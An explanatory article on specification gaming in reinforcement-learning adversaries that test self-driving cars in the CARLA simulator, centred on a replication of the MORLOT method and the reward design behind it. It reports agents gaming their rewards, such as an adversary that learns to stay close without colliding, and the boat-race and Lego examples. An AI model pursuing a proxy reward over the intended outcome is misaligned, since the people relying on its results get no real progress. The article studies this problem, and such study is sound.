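# Specification gaming when a dense distance reward is paired with a rare, large collision bonus in driving simulations

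## What is the agent in these simulations, and what is it rewarded for?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. It can arise in the simulated testing of self-driving cars, where researchers often train a second program, the adversary, to make the car under test crash. Crashes are rare even in a simulator, so designers commonly give the adversary a small reward at every step for being close to the car and a very large bonus if the two collide. An adversary trained on this reward may learn to get close to the car without hitting it. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) reported such a case in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. On one of three routes, their adversary got closer to the car during training but still caused fewer collisions than a program that picked its actions at random.

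### Testing a driving system in simulation

Road testing alone cannot establish whether a self-driving car is safe, because serious accidents are rare per mile. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. If the chance of a fatal failure on any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, and with *F* at the 2013 rate, this chance falls to 5 percent at 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet about 400 years.

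Simulated miles are far cheaper than road miles. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars in several American cities, reports nearly 200 million autonomous miles on the road and billions in simulation, where its engineers can also stage events too rare to record in traffic. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, under which manufacturers must demonstrate safety by methods that include simulation, track tests and road trials (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

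Giamattei and colleagues worked in CARLA, an open-source simulator that computes each vehicle's physics, draws the streets and traffic, and produces simulated camera and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser light). CARLA is a standard research tool, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered around 100 papers that use it. The driving system under test receives the simulated readings and sends steering, throttle and brake commands to one simulated car, the ego vehicle. Those commands change the scene, which changes the next readings. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) point out that small errors can accumulate in such a loop until the car breaks a safety requirement, and that tests on isolated inputs would often miss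 these failures.

### Why train a second agent to cause crashes?

A competent ego vehicle seldom crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, so running the simulator for longer is a slow way to find its faults. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for situations where the vehicle fails. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) stresses that finding many failures gives little information about how often they would occur on real roads, or how much of the range of driving conditions the search has covered.

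Earlier methods searched over starting positions and speeds, or over paths that the other cars would follow whatever the ego vehicle did. In their paper on the testing method *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) write that another car that cannot respond to the ego vehicle is less likely to provoke a realistic failure between the two. A trained adversary can respond, because it observes both vehicles at each moment and chooses its next move accordingly.

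Some of the crashes the adversary causes are not evidence of a fault in the driving system. If the adversary swerves into the ego vehicle's lane a metre ahead of it, no driver could have avoided the collision. If it brakes from a safe distance and the ego vehicle runs into it, the crash was avoidable and counts as a valid failure of the driving system. Humeniuk and colleagues separate the two kinds automatically, with rules that check whether the adversary left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Ul Haq and colleagues instead restrict their adversary's behaviour by hand to rule out trivial cases, such as a pedestrian running into the side of the car.

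### Reinforcement learning, with a car in front

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. In the tests described here, the agent is the adversary. The self-driving system has finished training and does not change, so for the adversary it is part of the surroundings, like the road.

Suppose that the adversary controls the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle. At each time step it receives the *state*, which is the positions, speeds and accelerations of the two cars, and picks an *action*. In the set-up of Ul Haq and colleagues, an action is a small adjustment, such as raising or lowering the throttle by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 or turning the steering by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. (Their adversary can also alter the weather, the light and the movements of a pedestrian.) The simulator then advances by one step and returns a new state and a number,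 the *reward*. This repeats until the *episode* ends, for instance because the cars have collided, time has run out, or the ego vehicle has overtaken the adversary's car and can no longer hit it. The adversary's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

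$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 today. Training aims at the return rather than just the next reward because an action's benefit may come only later. Ul Haq and colleagues give an example in four steps. The adversary first makes it rain, which reduces the tyres' grip, and then thickens the fog. Third, it speeds up the vehicle in front, so the ego vehicle detects no obstacle and accelerates too. Finally, it slows the vehicle in front abruptly, and the ego vehicle hits it. The third step widens the gap between the cars, so it is useful only because it helps cause the collision later.

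An untrained adversary has no information that such a sequence exists, so it has to try actions whose value is still unknown, which is called *exploration*. In a common scheme, the adversary takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value so far. ε typically starts at 1, so that every action is random, and decreases gradually during training.

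### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the algorithm moves one entry towards a better estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

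The reward just received is $r$, the new state is $s'$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the entry for "brake" in some state is 2, the reward is 1, and the best entry in the next state is 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 2.35. A collision therefore at first changes only the entry for the action immediately before it. The entries for earlier actions change when the agent passes through those states again, so the method depends on states recurring.

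A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs an estimated return for each available action, so it can apply what it has learned to similar states. Mnih and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2015. A DQN stores its past steps in a *replay buffer*, each as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and trains on small random batches from the buffer, so it can learn from the same step more than once. Consecutive moments of driving are nearly identical, and Delavari and colleagues explain that random batches break up that similarity and make training more stable. The DQN also computes its targets (the 5.5 in the example above) with a second copy of the network that stays frozen for a number of steps, because training can become unstable if the targets shift every time the network's estimates change.

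### Dense and sparse rewards

The most direct way to train an agent to cause crashes is to base its reward only on crashes. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with the following values: 1 if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both the ego vehicle and the adversary do, −1 if only the adversary does, and 0 otherwise. A reward that is zero except when a rare event occurs is called *sparse*. It reflects the goal accurately, but every action earns zero until the first collision, so the agent has no basis for choosing one over another.

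Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, quantify the difficulty. A learning algorithm uses samples to estimate how to change its policy. If one sample in a million carries information about crashes, then, under a simplifying assumption, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the algorithm could ignore the uninformative samples. Liu and Feng are considering ordinary driving. Collisions are far more frequent for an adversary in a simulator, but they are still rare. On a straight road in CARLA, the random actions that Giamattei and colleagues tried produced an average of 1.5 collisions with the vehicle in front in four hours.

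Near misses are more plentiful, and Liu and Feng count them among the informative events. This is the reasoning behind a *dense* reward, which the agent receives at every time step. Distance is the usual choice, since a simulator always has it to hand and two cars have to come close before they can touch. Adding rewards of this sort to guide an agent towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance is called *reward shaping*. (One form, potential-based shaping, pays only for changes in a score of the state and leaves the best policy as it was. A plain reward for closeness is not of that form.)

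Designers then combine the two. At each step the adversary receives an amount that grows as the distance shrinks, and in the step where the vehicles collide it also receives a collision bonus $B$. For an episode that ends at step $T$, the return is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} f(d_t) + \gamma^{T} B\,c$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the vehicles at step $t$, $f$ is the function that turns distance into reward, and $c$ is 1 if the episode ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. Ul Haq and colleagues set $f$ to one divided by the distance and paid a million points for a collision, in place of the distance reward for that step.

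*Dynasto* uses a gentler version of this reward on a two-lane highway. The distance reward is zero while the adversary keeps a safe distance. When the adversary gets closer than that, the reward is the shortfall divided by the safe distance. If both cars travel in the same lane at 25 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres, so a gap of 6 metres earns 0.4 per step. An episode lasts at most 40 steps. A valid collision adds a single bonus of 30 points. An invalid collision brings a penalty that depends on how far inside the safe distance the adversary was when it began the manoeuvre.

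In all these designs, the distance term is meant to guide the adversary toward a collision, but the formula adds the two terms together. The adversary therefore keeps the reward for being close even if no collision follows.

### When the unintended outcome is no crash

Rewards of this kind have gone wrong in other fields, and the result is often called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. In another, the designers of an agent for a boat-racing game wanted it to finish the course quickly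 and added a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the way. The agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks and did not finish the race.

The adversary's task is to collide with the ego vehicle, so an adversary that follows closely for a whole episode without making contact has failed, however much reward it has collected. The opposite error also occurs, when the adversary earns its bonus by ramming the ego vehicle in a way that no driver could have escaped. Humeniuk and colleagues use "reward hacking", a near-synonym for specification gaming, to refer to this second error.

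Researchers cannot detect either error from the reward total, because training has pushed that total up. To judge whether an adversary is useful as a tester, they count the collisions it causes and compare that number with the count for a *random baseline*, a tester that picks its actions at random.

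## What happened when a distance reward was combined with a million-point collision bonus?

The reward comes from MORLOT (Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing), a method for finding faults in self-driving systems. In 2023, Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT made a driving system break significantly more of its requirements than random testing did. Giamattei and colleagues reran the published code and found no difference between the two methods once both registered collisions in the same way. They then trained a DQN on the part of MORLOT's reward for getting close to the vehicle in front and colliding with it. Compared with random actions, the DQN caused about twice as many collisions on two routes and fewer on the third.

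### How MORLOT tests a driving system

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available system on CARLA's leaderboard. TransFuser uses a neural network to predict the path the car should take from front-camera images and lidar readings, then converts that path into driving commands. They ran the tests on three routes (Straight, Left-Turn and Right-Turn) in Town05, the only default CARLA map on which TransFuser had not trained. Each route began in sunny weather, with another vehicle 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and a pedestrian 20 metres away on a footpath.

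TransFuser had to meet six requirements: stay in its lane, avoid hitting the vehicle in front, avoid hitting the pedestrian, avoid hitting static objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time, and obey red lights. The adversary's task was to make it break as many of these as possible.

At every time step the adversary picked one of 17 actions. Four changed the throttle or steering of the vehicle in front, six changed the weather, fog or sun position, six changed the pedestrian's speed or direction, and one did nothing. Each action had only a small effect, so a sharp manoeuvre took many similar actions in a row.

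Each requirement had its own reward. For a collision with the vehicle in front, the reward at each step was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1/d & \text{if } d > 0 \\ 1{,}000{,}000 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ul Haq and colleagues chose a million because the adversary could not earn that much without a violation. The dense part was far smaller: Giamattei and colleagues give its range as 0 to 100. The rewards for the pedestrian and for static objects had the same form. For the lane and the destination, the reward grew as the ego vehicle strayed from the centre of its lane or remained far from the end of its route. Only the red-light reward was purely sparse.

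MORLOT kept a separate Q-table for each of the six requirements and updated all of them after every step. Among the requirements TransFuser had not yet broken, it picked the one that had just brought the highest reward, on the assumption that this one was closest to being broken, and took its next action from that table. If the vehicle in front was 10 metres away and the pedestrian 20 metres away, for example, it would use the table for the vehicle. The discount factor was 0.9, and the share of random actions fell from 100 percent to 10 percent over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour run.

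### The claim to beat random search

Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random search and with two evolutionary methods, which generate new test scenarios from the most promising earlier ones. They gave each method four hours per route and repeated every run ten times. A simulation took about five minutes on average, so one run could fit roughly 48.

The score for a run was the share of the six requirements that TransFuser broke. MORLOT scored higher than random search on all three routes, with *p*-values of 0.001 or less. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. When a random MORLOT run is compared with a random run of random search, MORLOT wins 91 percent of the time on Straight, 99 percent on Left-Turn and 94 percent on Right-Turn, counting a tie as half a win.

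Collisions with the vehicle in front accounted for much of the gap. MORLOT caused at least one in all ten runs on Straight, all ten on Left-Turn and two of the ten on Right-Turn, while the other three methods caused none. MORLOT also caused red-light violations in eight of its 30 runs, and the other methods again caused none. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the vehicle in front well enough to cause these two kinds of violation. In one MORLOT scenario, the vehicle in front stopped abruptly and then slowly left the view of the ego vehicle's camera, and the ego vehicle ran into it.

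### Collisions that the software did not count

Giamattei and colleagues used the original code and routes for their replication. They first checked that TransFuser drove all three routes without a violation when nothing interfered with it. They then ran each method 20 times per route for four hours, twice as many times as in the original study.

While reading the code, they found an undocumented setting named "RL" that determines how the software registers violations. CARLA's simulated sensors detect a collision when the bounding boxes (invisible boxes drawn around objects) of two objects overlap, and the software stores these detections in a file. When the setting is "true", the software reads and then deletes the file at every step, which is how MORLOT receives collision data. The code for random testing checks the file only at the end of an episode, so with the setting on "true" it can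 rely only on measured distances and counts a collision only when the distance reaches zero. The published package had the setting on "true" by default.

In most of the collisions that the sensors detected, the measured distance was small but above zero. The code measures the distance between the two boxes' centres, which can be some way apart when the vehicles touch. MORLOT's adversary still received the million points, because MORLOT's code set the distance to the collision threshold whenever a sensor reported a collision.

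Giamattei and colleagues ran the random baseline with the setting at True and at False, and call the two versions RANDOM_True and RANDOM_False. RANDOM_False uses the sensors, although one sentence of the paper mistakenly reverses the two. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run.

| Route | Violation | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
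| Straight | Collision with vehicle in front | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Straight | All six requirements | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left-Turn | Collision with vehicle in front | 9.60 | 9.20 | 0.00 |
| Left-Turn | All six requirements | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right-Turn | Collision with vehicle in front | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Right-Turn | All six requirements | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Without the sensors, random testing registered no collisions with the vehicle in front, as in the original study. With the sensors, it registered about as many as MORLOT. In every run, both methods made TransFuser break two to four of the six requirements, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant on any route.

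The distance-only version reproduced the original figures for random search, so Ul Haq and colleagues probably ran their baseline that way. This would also explain the missing red-light violations, because running a red light involves no distance between objects, and software that relies only on distances cannot register it. The two evolutionary methods had also scored zero on exactly these two requirements, which suggests they had the same problem, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun them.

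Ul Haq and colleagues later described the setting in the package's README file but do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) discuss MORLOT among earlier methods in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, but do not mention that the replication failed to confirm its advantage.

### Why MORLOT did no better than random actions

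Q-learning depends on states recurring, and in MORLOT they hardly ever did. Ul Haq and colleagues describe simplifying the state by dividing the road into a 10-by-10 grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place. But Giamattei and colleagues found that the state in the code was a string of the continuous values of all 19 variables, including positions, speeds, fog and light. A slight change in any of these values adds a new row to the Q-table. In three extra runs per route, the number of rows grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the adversary was nearly always in a state it had learned nothing about.

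MORLOT's rule for choosing between requirements also wasted time. The average reward per step was 12.1 for the vehicle in front, 9.0 for the pedestrian, 6.8 for static objects, 1.7 for the lane and 0.8 for the destination. On Straight, MORLOT usually found collisions with the vehicle in front and the pedestrian first. Static objects then had the highest remaining reward, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on them. The ego vehicle did not hit a static object in any run of either study because, according to Ul Haq and colleagues, these objects stand too far from the road. So a distance reward had already misdirected the search before Giamattei and colleagues began their own experiments with one.

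The reward for keeping the ego vehicle from its destination was highest at the start of the route and fell as the vehicle drove on, almost regardless of what the adversary did. It therefore gave little information about which actions were useful.

### A deep Q-network with a single reward

To test whether a better learner could use the reward, Giamattei and colleagues dropped five of the requirements and kept only the collision with the vehicle in front. They chose it because it was neither trivial nor impossible to cause on any of the three routes. They also cite crash data from California, where manoeuvres by other vehicles caused more than 80 percent of the accidents involving self-driving systems. They did not change Ul Haq and colleagues' reward formula.

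The experiment compared MORLOT's version of Q-learning, a DQN, and the random baseline with sensors as adversaries. The DQN was small, with three hidden layers of 38, 38 and 19 units. It used a discount factor of 0.9, like MORLOT, and a replay buffer of the last 2,000 steps. An episode now ended as soon as the ego vehicle had hit or overtaken the vehicle in front. Each adversary again had 20 four-hour runs per route. The collision counts cover the whole four hours, including roughly the first 50 minutes, when the DQN was still exploring. There was no separate test after training.

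Q-learning was again indistinguishable from random actions on every route, so its earlier failure was not due only to the number of requirements. The DQN did learn, although for the first 50 minutes it caused collisions at about the same rate as Q-learning and random actions. After that, it caused more or fewer collisions than they did, depending on the route.

| Route | Average distance during DQN training | DQN's collisions compared with random | DQN against random, *p*-value | Random's collisions per run, replication | Random's collisions per run, DQN experiment |
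|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Similar to random | About twice as many | 0.004 | 1.50 | About 1 |
| Left-Turn | Fell | Fewer | 0.0018 | 9.20 | About 11 |
| Right-Turn | Fell | About twice as many | 0.0029 | 0.45 | Fewer than 1 |

All three differences from random are statistically significant. On Straight, the DQN caused its first collision an average of about an hour earlier than the other two adversaries and needed less than half the time to reach the same number of collisions.

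Distance was a poor indicator of how often the vehicles collided. On Straight, the DQN doubled the number of collisions without bringing the vehicles closer together on average. On Left-Turn, it brought them closer but caused fewer collisions. Only Right-Turn showed both a shorter distance and more collisions. Someone who judged the training by distance alone would have missed the adversary's improvement as a tester on Straight and mistaken its decline on Left-Turn for steady progress.

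Giamattei and colleagues also plotted the average reward, which includes the collision bonus. On Straight and Right-Turn, it rose and stayed above the random baseline's, but on Left-Turn it was lower throughout. A collision adds a million points, while a step without one adds at most about a hundred, so the average depends mainly on how often the vehicles collided. On Left-Turn, the DQN increased its distance reward but received less total reward than the random baseline.

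### What the vehicle in front did on each route

On all three routes, TransFuser failed to avoid the vehicle in front whenever that vehicle had stopped with part of its body in the ego vehicle's lane. Sometimes the adversary caused this by braking to a halt there. More often, the vehicle in front hit an obstacle at the side of the road and came to rest with its tail in the lane. Driving into a stationary car looks like a real fault in the driving system, but Giamattei and colleagues did not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, so the number of valid failures is unknown.

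On Straight, the DQN learned to steer the vehicle in front into the obstacles on the right. It did much the same on Right-Turn, which was almost a second straight road in this experiment because every recorded collision happened on the long straight stretch before the bend. On both routes, steering to one side reduced the distance to the ego vehicle and also led to the crash with the obstacle blocking the lane, so the distance reward and the collision bonus favoured the same actions.

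In Left-Turn, by contrast, the bend comes soon after the start, and the first obstacle stands at the beginning of the bend, directly ahead of the starting point. If the vehicle in front drives straight on, it hits this obstacle and stops between the two lanes, where the ego vehicle runs into it. An adversary can therefore cause this collision without any skill, just by not steering.

Random actions tend to keep the vehicle in front driving straight. Only four of the 17 actions affect it, and they often cancel out, as when a step to the left follows a step to the right. In 100 random steps, the adversary steers left about six times and right about six times, and the two counts typically differ by three or four. At 0.01 per action, that leaves the steering only 0.03 or 0.04 from where it started, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the recorded paths, the vehicle in front did drive mostly straight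 under random actions, and most of the collisions on Left-Turn came after it had hit the first obstacle.

According to Giamattei and colleagues, the trained adversary learned on both Left-Turn and Right-Turn to steer so that the vehicle in front moved back towards the ego vehicle. None of its 17 actions engaged reverse gear. On Right-Turn, this steering eventually led to a collision. On Left-Turn it rarely caused one, because most collisions there depended on the vehicle in front going straight into the obstacle.

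On Straight and Right-Turn, the DQN adversary favoured actions that affected the vehicle in front or the weather. On Left-Turn, it also often changed the pedestrian's speed or direction, although the reward in this experiment did not depend on the distance to the pedestrian. Giamattei and colleagues describe the policy it learned on this route as suboptimal.

### The explanation that Giamattei and colleagues give

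They think the DQN on Left-Turn followed the immediate reward for closeness and did not learn, in the four hours available, to weigh it against the larger, later reward for a collision. Steering back towards the ego vehicle increases the distance reward at once. To earn the bonus on this route, the adversary would have had to keep the vehicle in front going straight until it hit the obstacle, then leave it there for the ego vehicle to hit. They conclude that the inverse of the distance does not always guide an adversary towards collisions, and suggest replacing it with an estimate of the probability of a collision.

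The recorded paths and the distance curves fit this account, but the experiments do not isolate the cause, because every DQN run used the same reward. If Giamattei and colleagues had also trained a DQN on the bonus alone and it had kept driving into the obstacle on Left-Turn, that would have been direct evidence that the distance term caused the problem. They also name other features of the set-up that slow learning. The state contains absolute coordinates, so two identical arrangements of the cars at different points on the route count as different states. Individual actions are so small that their effect appears only after many steps, which makes it hard to tell which were useful. But both features were present on all three routes, so they do not by themselves explain why the DQN did worse than random on only one.

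In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Giamattei and colleagues attributed the preference for immediate reward to the rarity of collisions. In the published version, they instead write that the agent has to find a trade-off between the two parts of the reward. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, since random actions caused far more collisions on Left-Turn than on the two routes where the DQN succeeded.

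### The same method with lanes and pedestrians

The journal version adds 960 hours of simulation with two of the other requirements, again with one reward at a time and 20 runs per route. In the lane-keeping experiment, the adversary earned more as the ego vehicle moved away from the centre of its lane, and received the million points if the vehicle left the lane. The DQN and the random baseline did not differ significantly on any route. On Left-Turn, each caused about four violations per run. Violations were rare on the other two routes. On Straight, the DQN caused a violation in three of its 20 runs and the random baseline in one. On Right-Turn, the DQN did so in two runs and the random baseline in none.

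In the pedestrian experiment, the reward was the inverse of the distance between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, with the same bonus for a collision. The DQN caused significantly fewer collisions than random actions on both Straight (*p* = 0.005) and Right-Turn (*p* = 0.02), and its average reward was also lower. On Left-Turn, it caused more collisions than random actions, but the difference was just short of significance (*p* = 0.0505). Giamattei and colleagues estimate that settling the question would take about 140 runs, or weeks of computing time.

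The DQN did significantly worse than random in three of the nine combinations of route and requirement. In all three, random actions caused collisions fairly easily, with 9.20 per run for the vehicle in front on Left-Turn in the replication, and 3.85 and 3.10 per run for the pedestrian on Straight and Right-Turn. Giamattei and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning is most useful where random testing rarely finds a failure. They published no distance curves or paths for the pedestrian runs, so it is unclear whether the adversary there also learned to stay close without colliding or did badly for some other reason.

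## Why did so large a bonus not decide what the agent learned?

The adversary received a million points for a collision and never more than about a hundred points per step for distance. But a reward affects training only through the steps in which the adversary receives it and later updates that reuse those steps. A reward of 10 at every step can therefore shape a policy long before a reward of a million that comes once in thousands of steps. Common safeguards against very large numbers can weaken the bonus further. Neither effect fully explains the result on Left-Turn, because collisions were most frequent there.

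### Finding the bonus and replaying it

Before the first collision, the size of the bonus makes no difference, because the Q-values reflect only distance rewards. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates how long this phase can last with an artificial task called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent has to pass through a row of *n* states to reach the only reward. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the episode. However large the reward is, random actions reach it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 20 states is about once in a million episodes.

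After a collision, the step that earned the bonus goes into the replay buffer along with all the uneventful ones. Suppose that the buffer holds 100,000 steps, that five of them ended in a collision, and that training draws random batches of 32. The chance that a batch contains at least one collision is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{100{,}000}\right)^{32} \approx 0.0016$$

or about one batch in 625. The original DQN trained on one batch of 32 for every four new steps, so it replayed each step eight times on average, whether or not anything important had happened in it.

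Giamattei and colleagues trained their adversary with a buffer of only 2,000 steps. A single collision in that buffer appears in about one batch in 63, but the buffer discards it after 2,000 more steps. At the original DQN's pace of training, the collision would still appear in about eight batches. The small buffer packs those replays into a shorter period, after which the network trains without any example of a collision until the next one occurs.

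The order of the replays also matters. Schaul and colleagues compared random replay with an idealised method that always replayed the stored step that would most reduce the network's overall error. On Blind Cliffwalk, the idealised method learned exponentially faster. Most random draws are wasted, because the agent learns nothing from a step in the middle of the row until the next step has acquired some value.

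### How the value of a collision travels backwards

A small example with a Q-table shows why one collision is not enough. Suppose the adversary makes one decision, at the start of each episode. If it steers, it gets close to the ego vehicle, earns 10 points, and the episode ends. If it goes straight, it earns 1 point in each of the first two steps and a million points for a collision in the third and last step. All Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the Q-values after each of four episodes.

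| Episode | What the adversary does | Steer, at the start | Straight, at the start | Straight, middle step | Straight, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes straight and collides | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | Steers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 3 | Goes straight and collides | 1 | 0.2 | 9,000 | 190,000 |
| 4 | Goes straight and collides | 1 | 810 | 25,200 | 271,000 |

The first collision raises only the value of the last step. After the second episode, the adversary's estimate is higher for steering (1) than for going straight (0.1), although it has already received a million points for going straight. The second collision passes some of the value back to the middle step, whose new estimate is 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1), or about 9,000. The decision at the start changes only after the third collision, and from then on going straight has a much higher estimated value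 than steering.

Even with a bonus of a billion, it would still have taken three collisions for the bonus's value to reach the adversary's decision to go straight. A larger bonus strengthens the adversary's preference for going straight once the value reaches that decision, but doesn't make it get there sooner.

After the second episode, the adversary explores less, going straight only when it takes a random action. If it acts randomly 10 percent of the time and has two choices, it goes straight in one episode in 20, so the two further collisions take 40 episodes on average. In every episode in between, the value of steering rises closer to 10. A four-hour run in the original MORLOT study could fit about 48 simulations.

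Unlike the table, a DQN can replay the three stored steps without driving the route again, and raising its estimate for one state also raises its estimates for similar states. But it computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which Giamattei and colleagues updated every 100 steps. If similar states did not share estimates, the value of a collision would move back about one step per update. A collision stays in their buffer for 2,000 steps, which allows 20 updates, so its value would move back only about 20 steps before the buffer discarded the collision. Sharing estimates probably extends this reach, by an unknown amount.

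### Small actions with late effects

Twenty steps is a short time for this adversary because each steering action changes the steering by just 0.01. Even 20 actions in the same direction change it by only 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This makes it hard to work out which earlier actions led to a later reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Only four of the 17 actions control the vehicle in front. If the adversary takes 100 random actions before a collision, about 24 of them change that vehicle's throttle or steering. The other 76 do not, but the same million points follow them. The adversary needs many collisions to tell the useful actions from the irrelevant ones.

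A single steering action also barely affects the next reward, and random exploration rarely produces a sustained turn. A net change of 0.2 becomes typical only after about 3,400 random steps, whereas an adversary that keeps steering the same way reaches it in 20.

The 19 state variables that Ul Haq and colleagues list do not include the current steering or throttle setting of the vehicle in front, although every driving action is a small change to one of these settings. The network has to infer the settings from the vehicle's movement, so two states that look alike can call for different actions.

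The typical collision adds another delay. The vehicle in front hits an obstacle and stops, and the ego vehicle runs into it some time later. The adversary's actions during the wait hardly matter, but they receive the largest share of the bonus's value because they are closest to it. The steering that caused the crash came earlier, so it receives much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of a million points is worth only about 27 points a hundred steps before the collision.

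The adversary may no longer be exploring much by the time it has enough collisions to learn from. If the DQN followed MORLOT's schedule, it took random actions only 10 percent of the time after the first 48 minutes. Once it had learned to steer left, exploration would make it steer right in only about 0.6 percent of steps (0.1 × 1/17), which is too rare to bring the vehicle back to a straight path.

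### What a million points does to a neural network

Deep Q-networks often include safeguards against large numbers, which can remove most of the bonus. The simplest is *reward clipping*. The first DQN, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent trained this way maximises how often it is rewarded, not how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Their agent with clipped rewards was indifferent between the two, while one trained on the true scores learned to hunt ghosts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that clipping is often acceptable for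 learning robust behaviour but is not the same as optimising the original score.

If rewards had been clipped in the driving experiment, a typical step and a collision would both have counted as 1, because MORLOT's distance reward for the vehicle in front averaged 12.1 per step. The adversary would then have had no reason to get closer. It would also have had good reason to avoid a collision, which would have ended the episode and prevented it from earning more points. But the DQN doubled the number of collisions on two routes and reduced the distance on two, so it probably did not train on clipped rewards.

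Another safeguard limits the effect of the prediction error, the gap between the target and the network's current estimate. With the standard squared loss, a larger error produces a larger update. The *Huber loss* behaves the same way for small errors, but the update stops growing once the error passes a threshold, often 1. With that threshold, an error of a million has the same effect as an error of 1.

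Suppose an action leads to a collision one time in ten, for a return of a million, and to a return of 10 otherwise. The squared loss would produce an estimate equal to the average return, 100,009. With the Huber loss and a threshold of 1, the estimate settles at about 10.11, where the limited upward push from the rare collision balances the small downward push from the nine ordinary outcomes. The bonus adds only 0.11 to the estimate, and it would add the same amount if it were a hundred points.

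*Gradient clipping* limits the size of a whole update. A batch that contains a collision still moves the network toward assigning collisions a higher value, but only by a fixed maximum. If one batch in 625 contains a collision, the other 624 can easily outweigh it.

Without any of these safeguards, the network receives the full million, which can disrupt its training. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that with a squared loss, doubling the size of the targets doubles the updates to the last layer but quadruples those to the earlier layers. Updates that are too large can make the network's predictions much worse.

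"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" shows how a rare, large target can interfere with learning from ordinary ones. In one experiment, a small network learned to output the values of binary numbers. Most were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without rescaling, the network did best with a very low learning rate, which protected it from the rare large value but meant that it learned almost nothing from the examples in between. Pop-Art, which continually rescales the targets to a standard range, worked best with a learning rate ten times as high and had much smaller errors. The rare value was only about 64 times the largest ordinary one, whereas the bonus in the driving experiment was about 10,000 times the largest distance reward.

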